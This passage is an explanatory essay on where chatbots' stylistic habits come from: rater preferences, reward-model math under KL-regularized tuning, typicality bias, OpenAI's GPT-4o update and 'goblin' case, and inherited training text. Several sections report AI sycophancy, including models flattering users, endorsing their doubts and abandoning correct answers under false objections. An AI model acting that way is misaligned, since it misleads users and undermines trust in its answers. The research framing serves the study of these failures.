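The words chatbots overuse may also come from raters' preferences. Juzek and Ward (2024) made an early attempt to test this in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* They identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that had suddenly become more common in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused. They then asked people to choose between abstracts with and without these words. The experiment was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of abstracts that used "delve" in the first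 sentence. Once people associate a word with chatbots, it is hard to measure how much they would have liked it before.

For their next experiment, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, excluded versions containing any of those 21 words. They had a small Llama 3.2 base model and its tuned counterpart continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020, and looked for words the tuned model used more often. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. They gave each word a score based on its percentage increase, so a text full of words like "nuanced" scored high.

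The tuned model then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords. Juzek and Ward chose 30 pairs of these versions, similar in length, with one high-scoring and one low-scoring version in each pair. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. They discarded nearly half of the possible ratings, leaving 4,039, mostly because participants had failed attention checks or answered too quickly.

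Participants chose the version with more of the overused words in 52.4% of cases. The preference is small, but chance is unlikely to explain it (p < 0.01), and it could matter if tuning enlarges it. Raters may not have noticed the words themselves. Someone could find an abstract slightly more professional because it contains "nuanced" without realizing that this is the reason.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence of why chatbots overuse certain words. The model wrote each version from scratch, so the two abstracts in a pair could also differ in clarity or detail. Juzek and Ward considered preference tuning the most likely source of the overused words, but the tuned Llama had also been through instruction tuning. The experiment shows that raters' taste could have spread these words, but not that it did so in Llama.

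### How far preferences match each trait

Strength scores are low for traits that seldom differ between two answers, so they are not ideal for comparing how much raters like each trait. The table below instead gives the approximate share of votes for the answer with more of the trait, counting only pairs that differed in it. The percentages come from Findeis and colleagues' kappa values.

| The answer... | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
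|---|---|---|---|
| uses more formal language | 53% | 62% | 65% |
| is more polite | 51% | 71% | 63% |
| compliments the user's question | 57% | 74% | 58% |
| admits more limitations or uncertainty | 41% | 53% | 48% |
| is more optimistic | 58% | 70% | 64% |
| expresses more emotion | 58% | 72% | 50% |
| uses more personal pronouns | 49% | 64% | 51% |

There is fair evidence that raters reward formality. They favoured it in all three collections, although only slightly on Chatbot Arena, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured it more than people did. Juzek and Ward's participants also slightly preferred abstracts with words such as "nuanced". But formal language is not necessarily dense, and people did not favour jargon as the reward models did. No experiment has yet changed only the number of nominalizations in an answer while keeping its content the same, so we don't know whether raters like chatbots'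 noun-heavy sentences or only tolerate them.

The evidence on politeness is mixed and depends on the kind of politeness. Compliments did at least fairly well in all three collections, while admitting uncertainty did badly on Chatbot Arena and made little difference in the other two. Raters' choices may therefore help explain why chatbots praise people's questions, but they do little to explain why chatbots hedge. Raters might well reward a "perhaps" that softens criticism to spare someone's feelings, though, which is not quite the same as admitting uncertainty.

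The evidence on emotion is also mixed. Raters in all three collections leaned towards optimistic answers, which fits Bian and colleagues' finding that preferred answers were more positive than rejected ones. The near-zero correlation with sentiment in HH-RLHF points the other way, though its method could easily have missed a modest preference. In PRISM, raters preferred the more hopeful answer but were indifferent to how much emotion an answer expressed. A preference for the mild, pleasant answers that chatbots often give would produce this pattern.

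Raters have at most a weak preference for impersonal answers. Those on Chatbot Arena and in PRISM were indifferent to personal pronouns, and MultiPref's raters preferred answers with more of them. The clearest evidence for the preference comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that preferred answers had a slightly less human-like tone in all five of their datasets. Some of that difference may reflect raters' dislike of padding and false claims to have feelings.

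The same tuning method could therefore produce different styles with different ratings. Votes like those on Chatbot Arena would mainly encourage long, organised, confident answers and have little effect on politeness, while PRISM's ratings would also encourage more polite and formal answers.

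## How tuning turns a slight preference into a strong habit

Raters' preferences about style are mostly slight, but tuning can turn them into strong habits. Juzek and Ward's participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words only 52.4% of the time, yet the tuned model in that study used "nuanced" 85 times as often as its base version. This can happen because preference tuning shifts the model towards whatever scores higher instead of matching the proportions in which raters vote, and a small difference in score can cause a large shift.

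### From votes to rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score, its reward r, and assumes that the difference between two rewards determines how raters vote:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If the rewards are equal, each answer gets half the votes. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the votes, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the vote shares. The gap can also be calculated from the votes, since it is the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters prefer A by 55 to 45, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

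### From rewards to habits

Tuning then looks for a model whose answers earn high rewards. With no other constraint, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out. Nobody would want that even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly, because a chatbot asked for a bedtime story should know more than one. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

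average reward − β × (average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)])

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives it, and both averages are over the tuned model's answers. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if tuning has changed nothing. A large β keeps the tuned model close to the starting model.

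*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible result, which goes as follows for a single request:

1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. So r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] must have the same value, c, for every answer.
2. Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − c/β.
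3. Taking exponentials, and leaving out the constant, gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Tuning multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model.

Suppose the starting model opens 20% of its answers courteously, and raters favour those answers by 55 to 45, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.20. The starting odds of a courteous opening are 20 to 80, or 0.25. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The new odds are 1.86, so the tuned model opens 65% of its answers courteously.

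| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of courteous openings |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |
| 0.02 | about 23,000 | over 99.9% |

With β = 1, tuning multiplies the odds by 55/45 once. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 55/45 ten times, and with β = 0.05, twenty times, which is how a narrow majority preference becomes a near-universal habit. At β = 0.05, even a 52.4% preference would raise the share from 20% to 63%.

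The penalty determines where the rise stops. At β = 0.1, going from 20% to 65% adds 0.090 to the average reward and 0.048 to the penalty. Going from 65% to 93% would add another 0.057 to the reward but another 0.079 to the penalty.

The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. They used β = 0.02 in an experiment, but that small value doesn't mean every slight preference became universal.

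### Where the example breaks down

The example assumes that answers differ only in how they open, but the result also holds if they differ in other ways that are unrelated to the opening. If courteous answers also tend to be less accurate, and lose 0.20 of reward for that, the penalty cancels the bonus for courtesy and the share stays at 20%.

The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Developers may stop earlier, which would leave the habit weaker than the formula predicts. Training can also make the habit stronger than predicted. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks where an answer is either valid or not, and models that can't represent the ideal mixture of valid answers. It argues that, with a small β, training then tends towards a model that repeats a few safe answers.

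GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings, such as a weak penalty for departing from the original model, the best possible result under the training objective concentrates its probability on a narrow set of answers. A chatbot that gives everyone much the same answer may therefore result from training that worked as specified.

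### When tuning enlarges a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when tuning makes a behaviour more common. Each answer that the starting model might give to a request has a value exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the behaviour has become more common exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average exp(r/β) than the answers that don't. If the penalty is strong, comparing their average rewards is enough. The theorem covers any feature that an answer either has or lacks, so it applies to an opening compliment as well as to sycophancy.

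If the penalty is weak, tuning can favour a style that scores lower on average, because the exponential gives the highest scores enormous weight. Suppose brusque answers all score 0, while 99% of courteous answers score −0.1 and the other 1% score 1. Courteous answers then score lower on average. If they make up 20% of answers before tuning, their share falls to 19% with β = 1 but rises to 98% with β = 0.1, almost entirely because of the rare high scorers.

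The size of the change also depends on how mixed the starting model's answers are. Tuning multiplies the probability a behaviour already has, so it can't produce a behaviour whose probability is zero or increase one that always occurs.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization can amplify a bias but doesn't create it, so the bias must come from the reward, and ultimately from the raters. They trace it to pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. The direction of the bias depends on the average log-odds across these pairs, which can favor one answer even when the other wins most of them. If the agreeing answer gets 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten and 1% in the tenth, it wins most pairs, but its average log-odds are −0.28, so tuning with a strong penalty would make agreement rarer.

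Inferring raters' preferences from the reward assumes unlimited data and a reward model that closely fits the raters' choices, which real reward models don't always do. Those that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured jargon far more than people did, so tuning on their scores could make a chatbot use more jargon than people want. It is safer to say that optimization amplifies biases in the reward, whether they came from the raters or from how the reward model learned.

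Shapira and colleagues tested how common such biases are, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

They then drew several answers from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward, a simple way to push answers towards higher reward without further training. As the number of draws grew, sycophancy rose on questions where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others, in line with the theory. The experiment concerned agreement with factual errors, and a similar test for courtesy or enthusiasm would need separate reward measurements.

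### The pull of familiar wording

Raters may also reward wording simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

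plus a noise term. Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, log π_ref(y) is higher for text that a base model finds more probable, and α is the strength of the bias.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. It tended to be, and the estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so some of this preference may be good judgement.

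Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose all answers are equally good and α equals β, so the exponent is 2. Suppose also that the base model starts 20% of its answers with one stock phrase and 2% with each of 40 other openings. Squaring these shares gives 0.04 for the stock phrase and 40 × 0.0004 = 0.016 for the others combined. The tuned model therefore starts 0.04 / 0.056, or 71%, of its answers with the stock phrase.

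Typicality bias can explain why a chatbot keeps repeating the same few phrases. It is worse at explaining which style a chatbot ends up with, because it favours text that was already likely under the base model. A preference for familiar text is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did.

Tuned models seem to keep much of the variety that is missing from their usual answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers along with their probabilities, instead of one answer at a time, variety in creative writing rose by 1.6 to 2.1 times. A loss of variety is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, depending on the model and the dataset, a model's answers can be more varied than the target they should match.

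Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, give a reason to doubt that raters' taste for the familiar is the main cause of predictable writing. They had two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write very short stories at each stage of training. A base model from the other family then measured how surprising each story was per token:

| Change from the base model's stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
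|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| After DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% |

Nearly all the increase in the stories' predictability came before DPO, which suggests that raters' preferences were not the main cause. But each family's own final model assigned higher probability to the DPO stories than to the instruction-tuned ones, so DPO seems to have strengthened wording that is partly peculiar to the family.

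The same study tested whether tuned models would pass on a preference for predictable writing if developers used them as raters. When asked which of two stories was better, no tuned model favoured the more predictable one by even one percentage point more than its base model did. Nik Khah and Bahreini used only ten story prompts, so they couldn't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

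### Reward models and the wording of model families

Reward models can also favour the wording of particular language models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models 4,800 answers written by 24 language models. For each answer, they calculated how probable it was according to a given chatbot model, such as a version of Qwen, compared with a panel of others. A high figure means the wording is more typical of that model than of the others.

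Ignoring direction, the correlation between these figures and the rewards averaged about 0.1, but it was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some pairs of reward and language models. Some reward models scored a family's typical wording higher, and others scored it lower.

This probably comes from the preference data. Large public collections contain many answers by Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. If raters often chose one family's answers because they were more accurate, a reward model could predict those choices partly from the family's phrasing. Tuning a new model on its scores would reward that phrasing even in an inaccurate answer. This might help explain why chatbots from different companies sound alike, but Fein and colleagues measured only the correlation, which could arise partly because a family's typical answers are better.

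They also found that reward models penalise hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Training on rewards like these would make a chatbot hedge less about facts, though not necessarily when giving feedback.

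### When correcting one bias feeds another

The obvious way to stop an unwanted habit is to lower the reward for answers that show it. In the worked example, taking 0.20 off the reward for every answer with a courteous opening would keep the share of such answers at 20%. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty of this type for sycophancy and prove that it keeps sycophancy from rising while changing the result of ordinary tuning as little as possible. They did not train a model with it.

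A penalty on one feature leaves the rest of the reward in place, however, and features often go together. Lamparth and colleagues showed what can follow when they tuned a small Llama 3.2 model with a reward model and subtracted points for length. They compared the strongest penalty with none:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
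| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Tuning without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the tuning had worked.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They explain that hedges add length and reward models already score them lower, so a length penalty further encourages the model to drop them. A developer who asks only for brevity may therefore also remove some of a chatbot's negative politeness. The side effects are hard to predict, though. In the tuning experiment, penalising length did not significantly change sycophancy. An increase might have been expected, because in 14,375 answers by eight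 models to people who had behaved badly in a quarrel, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter.

Correcting a bias toward long answers can also go too far. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained on data chosen to remove that bias, sometimes scored a short wrong answer higher than a long correct one.

Standard tests can miss both problems because they score a fixed set of answers, while tuning changes which answers the model gives. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of the fixed set alone can distinguish a real correction from a substitution, even when the true quality of every answer is known. The remedy is to examine the tuned model's own answers and to measure several features besides the targeted one. None of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind.

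### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described two occasions when training had unintended effects on how ChatGPT talked. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Three days later it began to withdraw the update.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update discussed there added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

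The result can be sensitive to how the signals are weighted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal subtracts 0.3 from a flattering answer's reward and the users' signal adds 0.5. Flattery's net reward is −0.14 if the main signal has 80% of the weight, and +0.10 if the weights are equal. With β = 0.05 and a starting share of 20%, the first weighting reduces flattery to 1.5% of answers and the second raises it to 65%.

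Thumbs-up data may be especially prone to rewarding sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards favour sycophancy more when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, since people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings normally come from the person who asked.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive results.

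OpenAI's account is plausible evidence that user feedback contributed to the model's flattery, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The company calls it an "early assessment", and the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

### The goblins

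The second case is better documented. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in playful metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could select.

The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which could account for some of the mentions, so OpenAI looked at the rewards. It compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

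OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more common with the prompt, their use rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The formula for the optimum can't explain this, because it treats each request separately. In a real model, the same internal numbers produce the answers to every request, so training on one kind of request can change the answers to other kinds.

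The habit also spread through instruction tuning. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for later training, and it found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 was released without a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. By then OpenAI had retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

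This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI compared rewards for the same tasks and tracked the words through training. But it is still the company's own account, and it includes neither the underlying data nor the result of removing only the reward.

### From two cases to chatbots in general

Both cases make it credible that a reward can unintentionally create a conspicuous habit in a widely used chatbot, but they don't show how often this happens. OpenAI investigated them because users and staff noticed something strange, and a mention of a goblin is much easier to notice than an extra nominalization. Habits that arose in other ways, or that nobody minded, would be less likely to prompt a public explanation.

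In one case the reward came from users' clicks, and in the other from a system built to encourage a particular personality, rather than from ordinary raters' votes. These cases support the general claim that rewards shape style, but not the more specific claim that paid raters made chatbots courteous, upbeat or impersonal. The goblin example also makes it harder to assign a habit to one stage of training, because reinforcement learning produced examples that instruction tuning could then reinforce.

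OpenAI's method would also work for more ordinary habits. A developer could compare the rewards for answers to the same task with and without an opening compliment, a hedge or a dense string of nouns, and then track how often each feature appears during training. If the reward favoured compliments, and they stopped spreading when the developer removed only that part of the reward, this would be much stronger evidence that the reward caused the habit than any comparison of finished chatbots can provide.

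## Training text, length limits and other sources of the style

Raters are only one possible source of a chatbot's habits, as ChatGPT's goblins show. Habits can also come from the original training text, or from rewards that ignore tone altogether, such as those for short answers or correct code. Each source leads to different predictions:

| Source | What we should find if it causes a habit |
|---|---|
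| Original training text | The base model already has the habit, and so do other companies' models trained on similar text |
| Example answers for instruction tuning | The habit appears at instruction tuning and changes when the examples change |
| Text by earlier chatbots | New models pick up the habits of the particular model that wrote the text, even habits that no rater ever judged |
| Rewards for brevity or for correct mathematics and code | The habit appears during reinforcement learning, saves words, and is strongest in models with the most training of this kind |

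Several sources can feed the same habit, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

### Em dashes and the original training text

Em dashes are easy to count and have little to do with politeness or emotion. *The Last Fingerprint* compares how often they appear in essays on everyday topics by twelve tuned models from five companies. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, while the two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12.

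The paper's explanation starts with training text from the web, where much technical writing uses Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. Dashes in Markdown often separate one part of a document from the next. The paper suggests that models learn to mark such breaks, and that the em dash is the only mark of this kind that ordinary prose allows. A rival explanation is that the training text contains many nineteenth-century books, from a time when writers used more em dashes.

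If the training text created a surplus of em dashes, base models should show it. The only base model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, used four in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, well below the human average. Its tuned version used none in 9,241 words. This is a tiny sample. Even if both versions used em dashes equally often, all four would appear in the base model's text about 5% of the time, and more often if em dashes tend to cluster in the same essay. The tuned model's result is more reliable than the base model's, because the tuned model also used none in the roughly 20,000 words it wrote for the main comparison.

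OpenAI's tuning seems to have worked in the opposite direction, although this is an inference because the study had no OpenAI base model. The inference is reasonable because the companies' training texts probably overlap a good deal, and they would have to differ enormously to explain the gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama. OpenAI's models also differ from one another, and the later GPT-5.4 used only 1.43 em dashes per 1,000 words. Whether tuning strengthens or weakens a habit therefore appears to depend on the developer, as it did with Gemma's expressions of distress.

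### Answers written by other models

Anand and colleagues point out that developers choose polished, well-structured example answers and preference pairs. Other chatbots often write these texts, so a new model can copy an older one's wording. Juzek and Ward noted in 2025 that instruction tuning was not known to contribute to overused words, but mentions of goblins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 have since made such a link plausible.

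Habits can also pass from model to model through preference tuning, even when no human has compared the answers. For about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected answer. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the contrast between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. Further training on Qwen3-32B's reasoning made their instruction-tuned reasoning model worse, but pairing the same kind of text with poorer answers gave a useful training signal.

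That contrast can give a model habits that nobody chose. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B on 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly. When a simulated user objected to each answer, the model switched to a wrong one 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after DPO. Yet a user corrected a fact in only 11 of roughly 260,000 preference pairs, and the model did not give in to a false objection in any of those 11.

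The habit of giving in to objections apparently came from the two models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. After Blank and colleagues trained Olmo on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time, but the rate fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred. Since the texts were identical in both cases, this is unusually good evidence that preferring the larger model's answers caused the habit.

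The experiment measured whether models give in to false objections, which is different from politeness, and it did not measure compliments or nominalizations. But if a large model is also more courteous or uses more nouns than a small one, training on such pairs could pass on those habits too. They might then be mistaken for raters' taste, even though no rater was involved.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

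Some chatbot habits are rare in the text used at every stage of training. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models write 20,000 stories in response to bare requests such as "Write a story." The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. About half the stories had a lighthouse. Each model used a different name most often (Elias for Gemini, Mara for GPT and Elara for OLMo), but all four often wrote about lighthouses.

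The researchers then looked for these words in published novels and in OLMo 3's training data, which is public. These are the rates per million words:

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's original training text | Stories in OLMo 3's tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

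Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the tuning data (3.9%) contained any of the 11 words. A model that wrote the kinds of story it had seen most often would rarely mention Elias.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that tuning may work by elimination. Many stories in the tuning data are about copyrighted characters or contain adult material, and tuning may teach models to avoid both. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of every 100 stories feature famous cartoon characters, 36 are crude or sexual, and four are gentle tales about a lighthouse. A model that learns to avoid the first two kinds would have only the lighthouse stories left to imitate.

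They offer this as speculation and leave testing it to future work. For elimination alone to raise the share of stories with one of the 11 words from 3.9% to 88.3%, it would have to remove more than 99% of the stories without those words and none of the stories with them. Tuning probably also amplifies whatever is left, as it can amplify a slight preference. The request may matter too, because people who ask for a story often say what it should be about, so a model may have few examples to draw on when the request gives no topic.

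The 11 words were more common in the data for later stages of tuning. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories for instruction tuning, 8.0% of the preferred stories for DPO and 10.9% of the stories for reinforcement learning. Preference tuning may therefore have favoured these words, but the researchers did not count them in the rejected stories. If they were equally common there, DPO would not have trained the model to use them more often.

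Elimination could also produce an even, pleasant tone. If tuning teaches a chatbot to avoid obscenity, hostility, blunt political opinions and claims to have had a childhood, the writing that remains will be mild and rather impersonal, even if nobody prefers it for those qualities. Hamilton and Mimno studied names, jobs and settings, so extending their idea to tone is only a guess.

### Rewards for short and correct answers

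By 2026 some readers were complaining that chatbot prose had become too compressed to follow. One nickname for the style is "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, computer scientist Yuntian Deng says coding agents describe complicated relationships in very short statements, using technical expressions such as "load-bearing" and "gated on".

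Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted features that psychologists have linked to difficulty in reading. These invented examples show four of them:

| Feature | Harder version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | The key the tenant lost | The key that the tenant lost |
| Stacked nouns | A school bus route change notice | A notice about changes to the school's bus routes |
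| Noun used as a verb | Spreadsheet the costs | Put the costs in a spreadsheet |
| Thing doing what living beings do | The roof swallowed our budget | We spent our whole budget on the roof |

The researchers collected casual chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and from some smaller open ones. All nine used rare word combinations more often than people did. They also wrote more sentences in which inanimate things act like living beings, though only the essays had a human comparison for this measure. Most of the nine also used more stacked nouns and put related words further apart. The human texts were not a close match, because the researchers compared the chats with film subtitles and the essays with schoolwork by American students.

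As another check, Clark and colleagues used software to translate the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the content but changes the wording. Most of the difficult features became rarer, so easier wordings were available. The software's tendency to choose common wording for any text can't fully explain this, because the Llama models' texts changed much less than those of the recent models.

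Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code is responsible for the dense style. Automatic checks accept a correct answer however hard it is to read, and the limit on how much text a model can process at once favours fitting more into fewer words. Human raters are a less likely cause because they tend to prefer longer answers.

#### An experiment with a length penalty

The researchers tested the effect of penalizing length on a small tuned model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. The model had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. A program checked whether the sentence was correct, and the model lost a fixed amount of reward for every token. Many events could be worded correctly in two ways, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote". People use both, and are more likely to keep "that" when the words after it are hard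 to predict.

Without a length penalty or a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, the training runs diverged, and the share of shorter versions ended anywhere from 0% to 100%. Rewarding only correctness can therefore leave a model with an arbitrary habit. With even the smallest length penalty, the model chose the shorter version more than 98% of the time in the constructions where "that" is optional.

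A KL penalty made the change more gradual, as the formula for the optimum predicts. If the shorter version saves one token, tuning multiplies its odds by exp(λ/β), where λ is the length penalty per token and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The largest length penalty used, λ = 0.1 with β = 0.04, multiplies the odds by about 12, which would turn an even split into 92% for the shorter version.

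The model also became more likely to drop "that" in phrases that were not part of the training task, such as "sure that the door was locked". Of the four unrelated constructions that the researchers tested, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only without the KL penalty. A length penalty alone can thus make a model's grammar denser, though in this small model it did not increase the use of every word-saving construction.

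#### From short answers to impersonal ones

The same pressure could make writing impersonal without any rater liking it, though Clark and colleagues did not measure this. A coding assistant might report, "I think the export fails because somebody renamed the folder," or "Export failure: folder rename." If both pass the check, the second gets a higher reward because it is six words shorter. It also leaves out the speaker, the doubt and the person who renamed the folder. Counting each word as one token, even a penalty of 0.01 per token would multiply the odds of the shorter report by about 4.5 with β = 0.04.

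But brevity is a poor explanation for the wordier kind of chatbot prose. The friend's "your starter wasn't ready" is shorter and more personal than the chatbot's "an indication of insufficient starter activity". GPT-4o's paired phrases and trailing "-ing" clauses also add words. Reinhart and colleagues found many nominalizations in the tuned Llama's writing, but Clark and colleagues found that Llama's essays were among the closest to the students' in their verbs and word combinations. There may be two kinds of dense prose with different causes, one padded with nouns and the other clipped.

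The evidence about mathematics and code is weaker than the evidence about length. In the Olmo family, the difference between the original wording and the translated wording grew from the base model to the Instruct model to the Think model, which fits the hypothesis. But Karouzos and colleagues report that the Think model had also learned from examples by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It could have copied their wording instead of developing its own through training with rewards.

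### Training the style away

If chatbot style were built into the way language models work, further training on human text would do little to remove it. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested this with tweets in *When Detection Fails*. They took 11,000 human tweets on 11 controversial topics and asked four tuned models, including GPT-4o, to express the same views in a casual, social media style. They then trained the models on either 800 or 2,000 other human tweets and repeated the request.

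The table compares GPT-4o's tweets before and after this training with the human ones. A value of 0 means no overall difference, and 1 would mean every GPT-4o tweet had more of the feature than every human tweet.

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| "Private" verbs, such as "think" | 0.25 | 0.06 |
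| First-person pronouns | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Nominalizations | 0.11 | 0.05 |

After the extra training, most of the differences almost disappeared, although GPT-4o went from using too many hashtags to using too few. Before that training, it used more contractions and first-person pronouns than people did, apparently because it overdid the casual tone that the request called for. Reinhart and colleagues found the opposite in longer texts, so the model's writing is not impersonal in every register.

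A classifier trained to separate GPT-4o's tweets from human ones was 99.9% accurate before the extra training and still 71.6% accurate afterwards, so some traces of the model remained. Human judges' accuracy fell from 61.2% to 53.9%, close to guessing. The extra training cost between three cents and $26 per model.

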